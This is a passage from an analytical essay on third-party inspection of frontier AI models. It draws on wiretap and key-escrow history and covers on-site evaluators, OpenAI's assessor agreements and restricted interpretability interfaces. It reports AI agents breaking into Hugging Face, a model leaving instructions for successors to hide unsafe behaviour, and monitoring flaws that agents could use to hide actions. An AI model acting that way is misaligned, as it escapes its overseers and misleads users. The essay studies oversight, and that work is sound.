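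In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that callers could use the chip's strong encryption without giving the police access. Every call carried a block of data that let the police identify the chip and look up its key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until a false one passed.

There is no public record of anyone stealing Clipper keys, but few people bought the product, so thieves had little reason to try. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the government gave up its wider campaign for key escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and some American allies.

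### The Greek wiretaps of 2004–05

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed hidden software in three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece. It copied calls to and from about 100 mobile phones and sent the copies to other phones. The victims included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis use testimony to the Greek parliament to reconstruct how the software worked.

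The exchanges, made by Ericsson, had two components for lawful wiretaps. One copied the calls, and the other let staff enter the details of a court order and kept a list of these requests, so that an auditor could compare approved taps with actual ones. Vodafone had received the copying component in a 2003 software upgrade but had not bought the request component. The intruders used the copying component directly, and auditors had no list of approved taps that they could use to spot the unauthorised ones.

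This arrangement failed all three conditions for a reference monitor. The copying component did not check that anyone had approved a tap. The intruders could alter the software that was supposed to expose them. Typing six spaces after certain harmless commands switched off both the exchange's transaction log and the alarm that should have reported the log's shutdown. The intruders changed 29 of the exchange software's roughly 1,760 blocks of code, and the software was too large and old to check easily.

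In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated, found the intrusion and told Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software's removal four days later. Prevelakis and Spinellis think removing it warned the intruders before police could locate the phones that received the copied calls. Abelson and colleagues say the tapping lasted ten months, but the detailed timeline indicates about seven.

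Much of the evidence was already gone or soon lost. The exchanges kept transaction logs for only five days because billing records needed the same storage space. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs. It also destroyed visitor books under its normal retention rules. The Greek privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

Nobody has proved who did it. The Intercept (2015) raised the possibility that a rogue operation by the US National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible. According to a report listed by Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, a Greek prosecutor issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent. If American intelligence was responsible, an agency with wiretapping authority from the United States but not from Greece used the exchanges' wiretap function.

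### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the hackers reached the systems that carriers use to comply with such orders.

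*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports at least nine major providers among the victims, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty for telecom* (Jacobs) cites investigators who put the total at over 200 phone and internet providers, so most of the others were presumably smaller.

The Salt Typhoon hackers don't seem to have got in through the wiretap systems, although critics of wiretap laws often cite the hack as proof that giving police access also lets spies in. Jacobs reports that the hackers exploited flaws in routers and other equipment at the edge of the networks, which the companies would need even if police never tapped a call. Officials told Fortune (2024) that they thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information rather than surveillance programmes in particular. The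 wiretap systems were still valuable to hackers already inside the networks, because a foreign government could use them to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching.

The episode also shows how badly a government can neglect the security of access that it requires. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the US wiretap law obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It later revoked the ruling by two votes to one. Jacobs reports that the FCC's chairman thought the ruling went beyond what Congress intended and would impose vague, burdensome duties, and that the majority preferred voluntary measures. Carriers must still make wiretaps possible, but they no longer have that general duty to secure their networks. An authority that demands access to AI models should also require that access to be secured.

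### The dispute over exceptional access

*Keys under doormats* was a reply to the FBI director James Comey and the British prime minister David Cameron, who wanted police to be able to read encrypted messages. Its 15 authors, including Blaze, call this "exceptional access" and raise three general objections to it.

Their first objection is that giving police access to encrypted messages would reverse good practice. Many messaging services use forward secrecy, which means creating a new key for each exchange and then deleting it. Someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages, because the keys no longer exist. If police must be able to read old messages, somebody has to keep a way of opening them, and a thief could steal it.

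"Keys Under Doormats" also objects that exceptional access would make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws, and that features that work in secret are even harder to test. When the NSA tested telephone switches built for lawful wiretaps, it found security problems in every one.

Finally, the stored keys would be worth great effort to steal. Security engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues think police could not accept either precaution, because they want access quickly. The researchers add that every country would want its own access, and they ask whether a British developer with Chinese users would have to give the Chinese police access.

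Comey answered that he wanted a front door, designed from the start under clear laws, rather than a hidden weakness. That would make the access easier to review, but a thief could still use stolen keys. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging service could secretly add an investigator to a conversation. This would avoid storing keys, but users could no longer trust the list of people in their chats.

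Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a scheme for phones that answers more of the objections. The manufacturer would hold a key that could unlock a phone, but only for police who physically had it, and unlocking the phone would permanently disable normal use. Nobody could then search a phone remotely or without its owner noticing. Critics replied that the key would be hard to guard because the manufacturer would need it constantly to handle requests from thousands of police forces.

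Abelson and colleagues have the stronger argument about messages, mainly because nobody has shown how to serve so many police forces quickly and securely. They accept that escrow works tolerably well within one company or a well-regulated industry in one country. Many companies, for example, already hold spare keys to the laptops they issue.

### One model compared with millions of phones

Inspecting an AI model is more like opening a company laptop than tapping the world's phones. Perhaps a dozen leading developers exist, each with a limited number of inspectors. Most inspections can wait a day, so the keys can be split and kept offline, which Abelson and colleagues thought impractical for police access. The developer knows about the inspection, so the software's workings don't have to be secret and outsiders can test it openly. Forward secrecy is not an issue because the developer keeps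 its weights anyway.

Another difference is that a developer's staff can already access the weights. Exceptional access to an encrypted message gives a third party something that only the sender and recipient had. An inspector of a model could use the employees' existing route, with stricter limits than theirs, so the extra risk would come from adding users to that route rather than from creating a new one.

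A thief would, however, gain more from the key to a checkpoint than from the key to one phone, because it opens the whole model rather than one person's messages. Replacing the key, as a phone's owner can do, would not bring back stolen weights. A state might therefore spend far more on attacking one inspection system for AI than on attacking any one phone. Egress limits would still slow down a thief who had the key.

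The objection about several countries also still applies. If the EU, the United States and China each demanded access to the same model, each would add users, software, and officials whom a spy could recruit. Inspectors from several countries could share one access system and set of rules, but each government would have to trust a system it did not control.

### When the overseer is the weak point

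The overseer's own computers are a target too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI detected an intrusion into a system that held records from court-approved surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the intruders came in through an outside supplier and that officials suspected China. *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) describes November reports of a breach of the FBI's national database of warrants and criminal records, which the bureau had not publicly confirmed. An AI regulator is unlikely to defend itself better than the FBI, so it should avoid holding weights and keep as few passes, test questions and unpublished findings as its work allows.

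Authorised people also abuse their access. Abelson and colleagues report that between 1996 and 2006 insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists, probably for money. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the US Senate about 12 confirmed cases from the previous decade in which staff deliberately misused surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. The NSA learned of some cases only because the person confessed.

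An AI inspector would face other temptations. Advance knowledge that a major model had failed a safety test would be worth a lot to a share trader. A rival might offer the inspector a job. A government's inspectors could also come under pressure to tell its intelligence agencies about a model's hacking abilities, and their superiors might consider this a duty rather than misuse. Separation of duties offers little protection when everyone who must approve a request works for the same government. This is another reason to give some of the approvals or key shares to an independent body.

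### Who reads the logs

A log deters misuse only if somebody reads it. An NSA audit caught one employee within days after he searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses. Prevelakis and Spinellis write that Vodafone and Ericsson had all the information they needed to discover the Athens taps long before the text messages failed, but that nobody was looking for taps.

Inspectors are easier to watch closely than the developer's own staff, who usually have wider access, because there is much less activity to review. Inspectors might make 50 requests a day, and a person could read every one. If the developer's staff and programs access its models ten million times a day, and the detection software wrongly flags one access in 10,000, the security team will face 1,000 false alarms a day.

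The Greek case suggests first comparing the requests that people approved with what actually happened to the weights. Separate machines, run by different administrators, should keep these two records. Any access without a matching approval needs an explanation. Both records should be kept for much longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed. In Athens, the intrusion went unnoticed for over five months.

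The developer and the regulator both have a claim to an inspection's logs, and either could misuse them. The developer wants to check that nobody is stealing the weights, but a full log would also show it the test questions. Switching the log off, as the European Commission may require, protects the questions but removes the record the developer would use to check for theft.

Encrypting part of each entry would be better. The developer could see who connected, when, to which checkpoint, and how much data left. The questions and answers would stay encrypted under a key split between the developer, the regulator and an independent auditor, any two of whom could open them. The developer would still notice two terabytes leaving during a test that should produce a few pages of results. It would learn something from the timing and size of the queries, but much less than from reading them. If it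 suspected a theft, it would have to persuade the regulator or the auditor to help open the record.

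## Inspectors working inside the developer's offices

Inspectors can examine a secret without taking a copy if they work in the owner's building, on the owner's equipment. This is a long-established practice, and American patent cases often depend on it, because one company's experts may have to read a rival's source code to check whether it uses a patented invention. Under a model order from the federal court for northern California, the owner puts the code in a clean room, a secured room with a computer that has no network connection, and the experts may take away only limited printed passages. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy or transmit the code.

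Companies planning a merger use clean teams for a similar purpose. A clean team is a small group that sees both companies' prices and customer lists but takes no part in setting prices. If the merger fails, everyone else at the two companies can keep competing without having seen the rival's plans.

Governments have also inspected technology this way. From 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearances examined its source code. A board led by an official from the intelligence agency GCHQ supervised the centre and published harsh findings about Huawei's engineering, so an inspection paid for by the company can still be critical if somebody else is in charge. But in 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that British networks were running the code it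 had examined. An AI inspector has the same problem when the developer chooses which model to load onto the inspector's machine.

### What each precaution prevents

A developer that lets inspectors into its offices can lose secrets through copied files, conversations, the inspectors' memories and published reports. Requiring inspectors to use the developer's computers, which stay in the building, prevents them from taking files away and keeps out any malicious software on their own laptops. But inspectors then have to keep their notes and test questions on machines the developer controls, and trust it not to read them.

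Escorts stop inspectors from entering the wrong room or photographing a screen. Escorts may also hear what employees tell the inspectors, which could make an unhappy employee less candid.

Vetting is meant to keep out spies and people with a record of dishonesty. OpenAI's rules for its subcontractors show how thorough it can be. A subcontractor must verify each worker's identity to a demanding US government standard, check their education and past jobs where the law allows, and generally search for criminal records everywhere they have lived or worked in the previous seven years. OpenAI may treat evaluators differently. Vetting covers a person's past, so even a thorough check can't predict whether a rival will later offer them a job.

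Confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods restrict how evaluators can use what they remember. An evaluator can't memorise two terabytes of weights but might remember a training technique after hearing about it once. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue an evaluator who passes the technique on, but only if the developer finds out. A cooling-off period bars the evaluator from working with a rival for a time, after which the technique may be out of date.

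Redaction means removing passages from a report before publication. It lets evaluators see secrets that their readers don't.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate.

According to Mother Jones, the researchers initially had only two days on site. Reuters reported in October that they eventually spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after telling OpenAI about gaps in the data. Neither account suggests that OpenAI deliberately withheld the missing transcripts. But the researchers could ask only about the gaps they noticed, and if they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on an incomplete record.

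Even the records they had were too much for three people to read. According to Mother Jones, their report says they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which were much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". That seems fair, although the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. More access would not have solved this problem without more people or time.

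OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. Reuters says METR and Redwood also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

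That admission is to their credit, but it exposes a weakness in any inspection by invitation. Even without a threat from OpenAI, evaluators who want developers to invite them back have a reason to be gentle, and readers can't tell how much this affected the wording.

### Private reports and public summaries

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it more control over what evaluators published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's agreements with outside testers, which required them to get its written approval for any publication. OpenAI's confidential information included its unreleased models, their outputs, and the testers' own work based on them. It also included the terms of the agreement, so a tester needed permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to keep secret. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and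 factual accuracy, and it let METR, Apollo Research and Irregular publish reports, but the extracts do not limit the grounds on which it could refuse approval.

METR used a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This lets a company withhold the evidence for a conclusion without rewriting the conclusion. METR assesses companies rather than individual models and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so a company can't escape scrutiny just by keeping its best model unreleased.

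The closest thing to a clean room at an AI company was a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Both researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. In return, they could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

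The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The results are good evidence for working on site, because an evaluator who only questions a model can't read the code that monitors it.

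OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. To judge the summary, readers need to know if a paragraph is missing, and disclosing this would help an attacker very little. It is still sensible to keep an exploit itself secret until the developer has fixed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

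### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems for a period. Reuters reports that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day. Altman promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

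OpenAI followed this with a list of areas to assess and principles for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, at least at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. The companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and forbidding evaluators to work inside two AI companies at once.

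One difficulty is that a company's valuable secrets may also be evidence about risk. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its behaviour, can make the model increasingly favour its graders' preferences over its users' instructions. To explain why a particular model had this fault, an evaluator might have to describe how the developer trained and scored it, which a rival would also like to know.

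Both companies disputed parts of the account. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. This lets Anthropic decide when a firm no longer needs its approval, which gives the firm a reason to make its first reports agreeable to Anthropic.

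Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. Anthropic could block Faculty's reports if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture's business interests make that trust harder to earn, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude.

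### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Each assessor has a different task and sees different material.

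| Assessor | What it examines | Models and records | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; results of training runs, with available reasoning traces; flagged behaviour | Two reports, with possible redactions |
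| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning traces; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | One report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
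| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internals | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will have more time than the other assessor with a fixed period. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models to subvert safety controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

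Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will run a six-week embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI from early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will take no payment, though OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and a workspace. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside testers, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the results.

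METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of the monitoring system.

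Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the least like an independent inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't give its public findings the same weight as an audit.

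### The six protocols

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the rules for assessors under six headings. Apollo Research and Transluce describe terms that show how these rules work in practice.

"Scoping and iteration" covers what the assessors may examine. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This right to report is more useful than the promise about unfavourable material because outsiders can see a pattern of refusals even though they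 can't verify OpenAI's motives.

Transluce works in "a secure, on-site environment" on equipment that OpenAI provides. It may use some of its own tools and tests there, so it does not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's software. OpenAI would then have to resist the temptation to read those tests or train on them.

"Oversight and dispute resolution" says where assessors can take a complaint. Transluce must first go to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so someone outside the company's management can act on a finding the public can't see. However, the committee is still part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

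The fourth protocol, "Employee discussions and attestation", is the most restrictive. Attestation here means that the company formally confirms information, unlike hardware attestation, which identifies the software on a machine. OpenAI selects the authorised employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

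Requiring confirmation protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of a report unless Apollo can find the same fact in the records. This problem is less serious because Apollo may mention a refusal to confirm, and repeated refusals would look suspicious.

"Conflict disclosures and cool off periods" concerns evaluators' other interests. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality, and must approve each person. Long cooling-off periods would be a problem in such a small field, because an evaluator who had just inspected one developer could not inspect another, which would also prevent useful comparisons between companies. A cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job at a company they assessed would protect the public rather than the developer's secrets.

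"Publication and responsible disclosure periods" determine when and how findings are published. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Apollo's agreement also allows redaction of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts and on the terms METR and Redwood accepted for their study of the monitoring system.

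### What the evaluators had asked for

Before these agreements, evaluators and researchers published their own terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It appeared on 18 September with over 100 signatories, and Reuters counted more than 200 in October. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity.

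The letter has five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the developer, with full editorial control and no other significant business with it. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have access equivalent to that of the developer's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

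OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition on variety, because it has chosen four organisations with different tasks. It partly meets the condition on openness, because Transluce can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee and publish its terms. But the letter would allow only time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, whereas "other non-public information" could cover almost anything OpenAI has not announced.

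Transluce's published terms contain no protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that loses access after a critical report may struggle to prove that the report was the reason.

The agreements fall furthest short on the access condition. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing needs employee-equivalent access because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before the final version exists. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about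 a model, for example that it has never tried to subvert its developers during internal use. The agreement lets Apollo investigate all four, but only within limits that OpenAI helped set.

These organisations might have got better terms by refusing, but OpenAI could instead have chosen less demanding evaluators. Accepting the terms seems defensible as long as they can publish the limits of their work. Without that right, a narrow assessment could do harm by making people think outsiders had checked more than they had.

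The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions, as an example of how to codify such terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was an early use of the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If more evaluators do the same, readers can compare assessments without studying every contract. But the standard doesn't oblige a developer to grant anything, and the letter's signatories want such conditions to become enforceable.

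### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

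She also objected that assessors, unlike employees, cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show that someone raised a concern the day before a team approved a model, while the formal documents may record only the approval.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if all of this is true, the access may not be employee-like. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but Altman knew about it when he made the promise.

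OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back".

Boise State Public Radio reports the employees' worry but not OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, so the episode is weak evidence that the company punished them for supporting outside scrutiny. Korbak's criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on whether it did. He had seen an outside investigation from OpenAI's side. His main point is that auditors need employee-level access instead of a specific job, which Apollo had also argued before it signed.

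### Which restrictions protect secrets

A restriction on inspectors is justified on security grounds if removing it would help a thief, rival or attacker, and if no milder rule would work as well. Rules that require developer-owned devices, checks on visitors and confidentiality agreements easily pass this test. Delaying a report while the developer repairs a vulnerability also passes, if the delay has a deadline. Without a deadline, the developer could postpone an unwelcome report by leaving the vulnerability unrepaired.

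It is reasonable for a developer to approve individual evaluators if it must give a specific reason for rejecting one, such as a recent job with a rival. If it can reject anyone without explanation, it can keep out its harshest critics. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lists the issues for which OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff, which is better than an open-ended veto.

Approved interview lists are harder to defend. The developer has vetted the evaluators and they have signed confidentiality agreements, so private conversations add little risk of theft, though an engineer might mention an unrelated secret. The developer could handle this by telling staff which subjects are off limits, and it could still redact the report. Requiring evaluators to tell management before they talk to a worried employee mainly protects management.

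Full access to internal messages would expose customers' data, personal matters and years of research ideas, but a complete ban on reading them also goes too far. A developer could let evaluators search the channels that deal with the model they are assessing, after someone independent has removed personal information. This would still show evaluators more than OpenAI wants to, but much less than its employees can see.

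The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is only partly justified. A detailed report might tell rivals what an unreleased model can do and how soon it might appear. But Apollo thinks the most serious risks may come from these models, and outsiders have no way to test them. A short statement that an internal model tried to disable its monitoring would reveal little of commercial value if it left out the model's name and design. It could badly damage the company's reputation, but that is a poor reason for secrecy.

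OpenAI has other reasons to limit what outsiders write down. ITPro reports that California sued it in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An evaluator's account of further failures could become evidence in such a case. Reuters notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public, after which a bad report could cost investors a lot of money.

Since a developer has both good and bad reasons to withhold a finding, it should not make the final decision on redactions. The evaluator could send the disputed passage to a body that already has a duty of secrecy and doesn't answer to the company, such as the EU's AI Office. That body could read the passage in full, decide which parts would help an attacker, and require the developer to publish the rest.

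## Inspection through a restricted interface

An overseer can analyse a model's internals without receiving them. The weights stay on the developer's machines, which run the overseer's analysis alongside the model and return a filtered result. This is called de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count it among the technical safeguards that could let evaluators see more without making leaks much more likely.

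Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model represents the difference between honest replies and lies. The evaluator sends in 1,000 labelled replies, half honest and half false. The developer's machines feed these to the model and copy the activations at one layer. They train a probe on 800 of the replies and test it on the other 200. The interface then returns only the share of the 200 that the probe classified correctly. The probe has to be trained on the developer's machines because a probe made for one model generally doesn't work on another, whose activations are arranged differently. The evaluator doesn't receive the probe because its weights would describe a direction in the model's activations.

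People using an interface don't need a desk or an escort, as embedded evaluators do, so a developer could serve many more of them. But interface users can't ask an engineer why a layer behaves oddly.

### Tools an interface can offer

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a proposal from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, for an interface that would offer activation capture, steering, analysis of expert routing, and input gradients. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, whose hosting service Pour Demain used for its trial, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

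Activation capture relies on hooks, small pieces of code that copy a layer's numbers as the model runs. The UK's AI Security Institute has published vllm-lens, a library of such hooks. On a researcher's own computer, the copies go to the researcher, but a restricted interface would send them to a probe or another approved program.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. An evaluator could subtract the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that look like tests, and treat the difference as the model's direction for "this is a test". Removing that direction while the model handles a request that invites misbehaviour shows whether it behaves worse when it no longer recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to be able to do this, and notes that white-box steering was part of the alignment tests on Anthropic's Mythos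 Preview.

Expert routing exists only in models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A record of the router's choices might show that questions about viruses go to experts that other questions seldom use. The evaluator would then know where to look for dangerous knowledge, but not whether the model would reveal it.

Input gradients can indicate which words in a prompt contributed most to a refusal, and therefore which words an attacker might change.

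The same approach works for training records. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which outsiders could query a private training dataset without direct access to it. An evaluator could use such a query to count the documents that contain questions from a safety test.

The number of layers an interface needs to open depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, the number of layers it could access and the number of queries it could make. Network size and the number of queries mattered more than layer access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups.

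Access was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether the developer had reported a classifier's real response or its response to a different input. The layers nearest the input helped most. In the last task, the auditors looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Only the first hidden layer opened to them was crucial, and further layers did not always help them detect kinds of lie they had not trained on.

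A developer could therefore open a layer or two for a particular question and keep the rest closed. If it refused to open any, an evaluator measuring unfairness could ask for more queries instead, but one checking for faked responses would have no good substitute. The exact amounts won't apply to frontier models, since two of the tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. Goyal and colleagues point out that a better-designed auditor might achieve more with the same access.

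### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines such tools into a "de facto glass-box" design. The design is meant to find faults that questioning a model may miss, such as suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove.

Evaluators would work through an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which "exposes analytical signals without revealing raw parameters". The interface would be standardised, so an evaluator might write a test once and run it on several companies' models. For this to work, the commands would need to suit models of different sizes. For example, a test could request the layer halfway through a model instead of layer 40, which is two-thirds of the way through a 60-layer model but one-third of the way through a 120-layer one.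 This wording also avoids revealing how many layers the model has.

Results would leave through an egress pipeline, a controlled exit meant to limit how much anyone could extract. The interface and pipeline would run on confidential computing, which uses enclaves to hide the work from whoever operates the machines.

The design includes a formal threat model, which states who might attack the system and what each attacker could do, and an analysis of the remaining risks. *INTCC* (2026) is a framework for confidential data processing rather than AI audits, but its list of attackers fits an inspection interface well. The company hosting the machines may try to read their memory. An evaluator submitting analyses may use permitted commands to extract secrets. Whoever checks the records of those analyses may learn too much from them. The evaluator is probably the hardest of these attackers to stop,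 because each command looks legitimate by itself.

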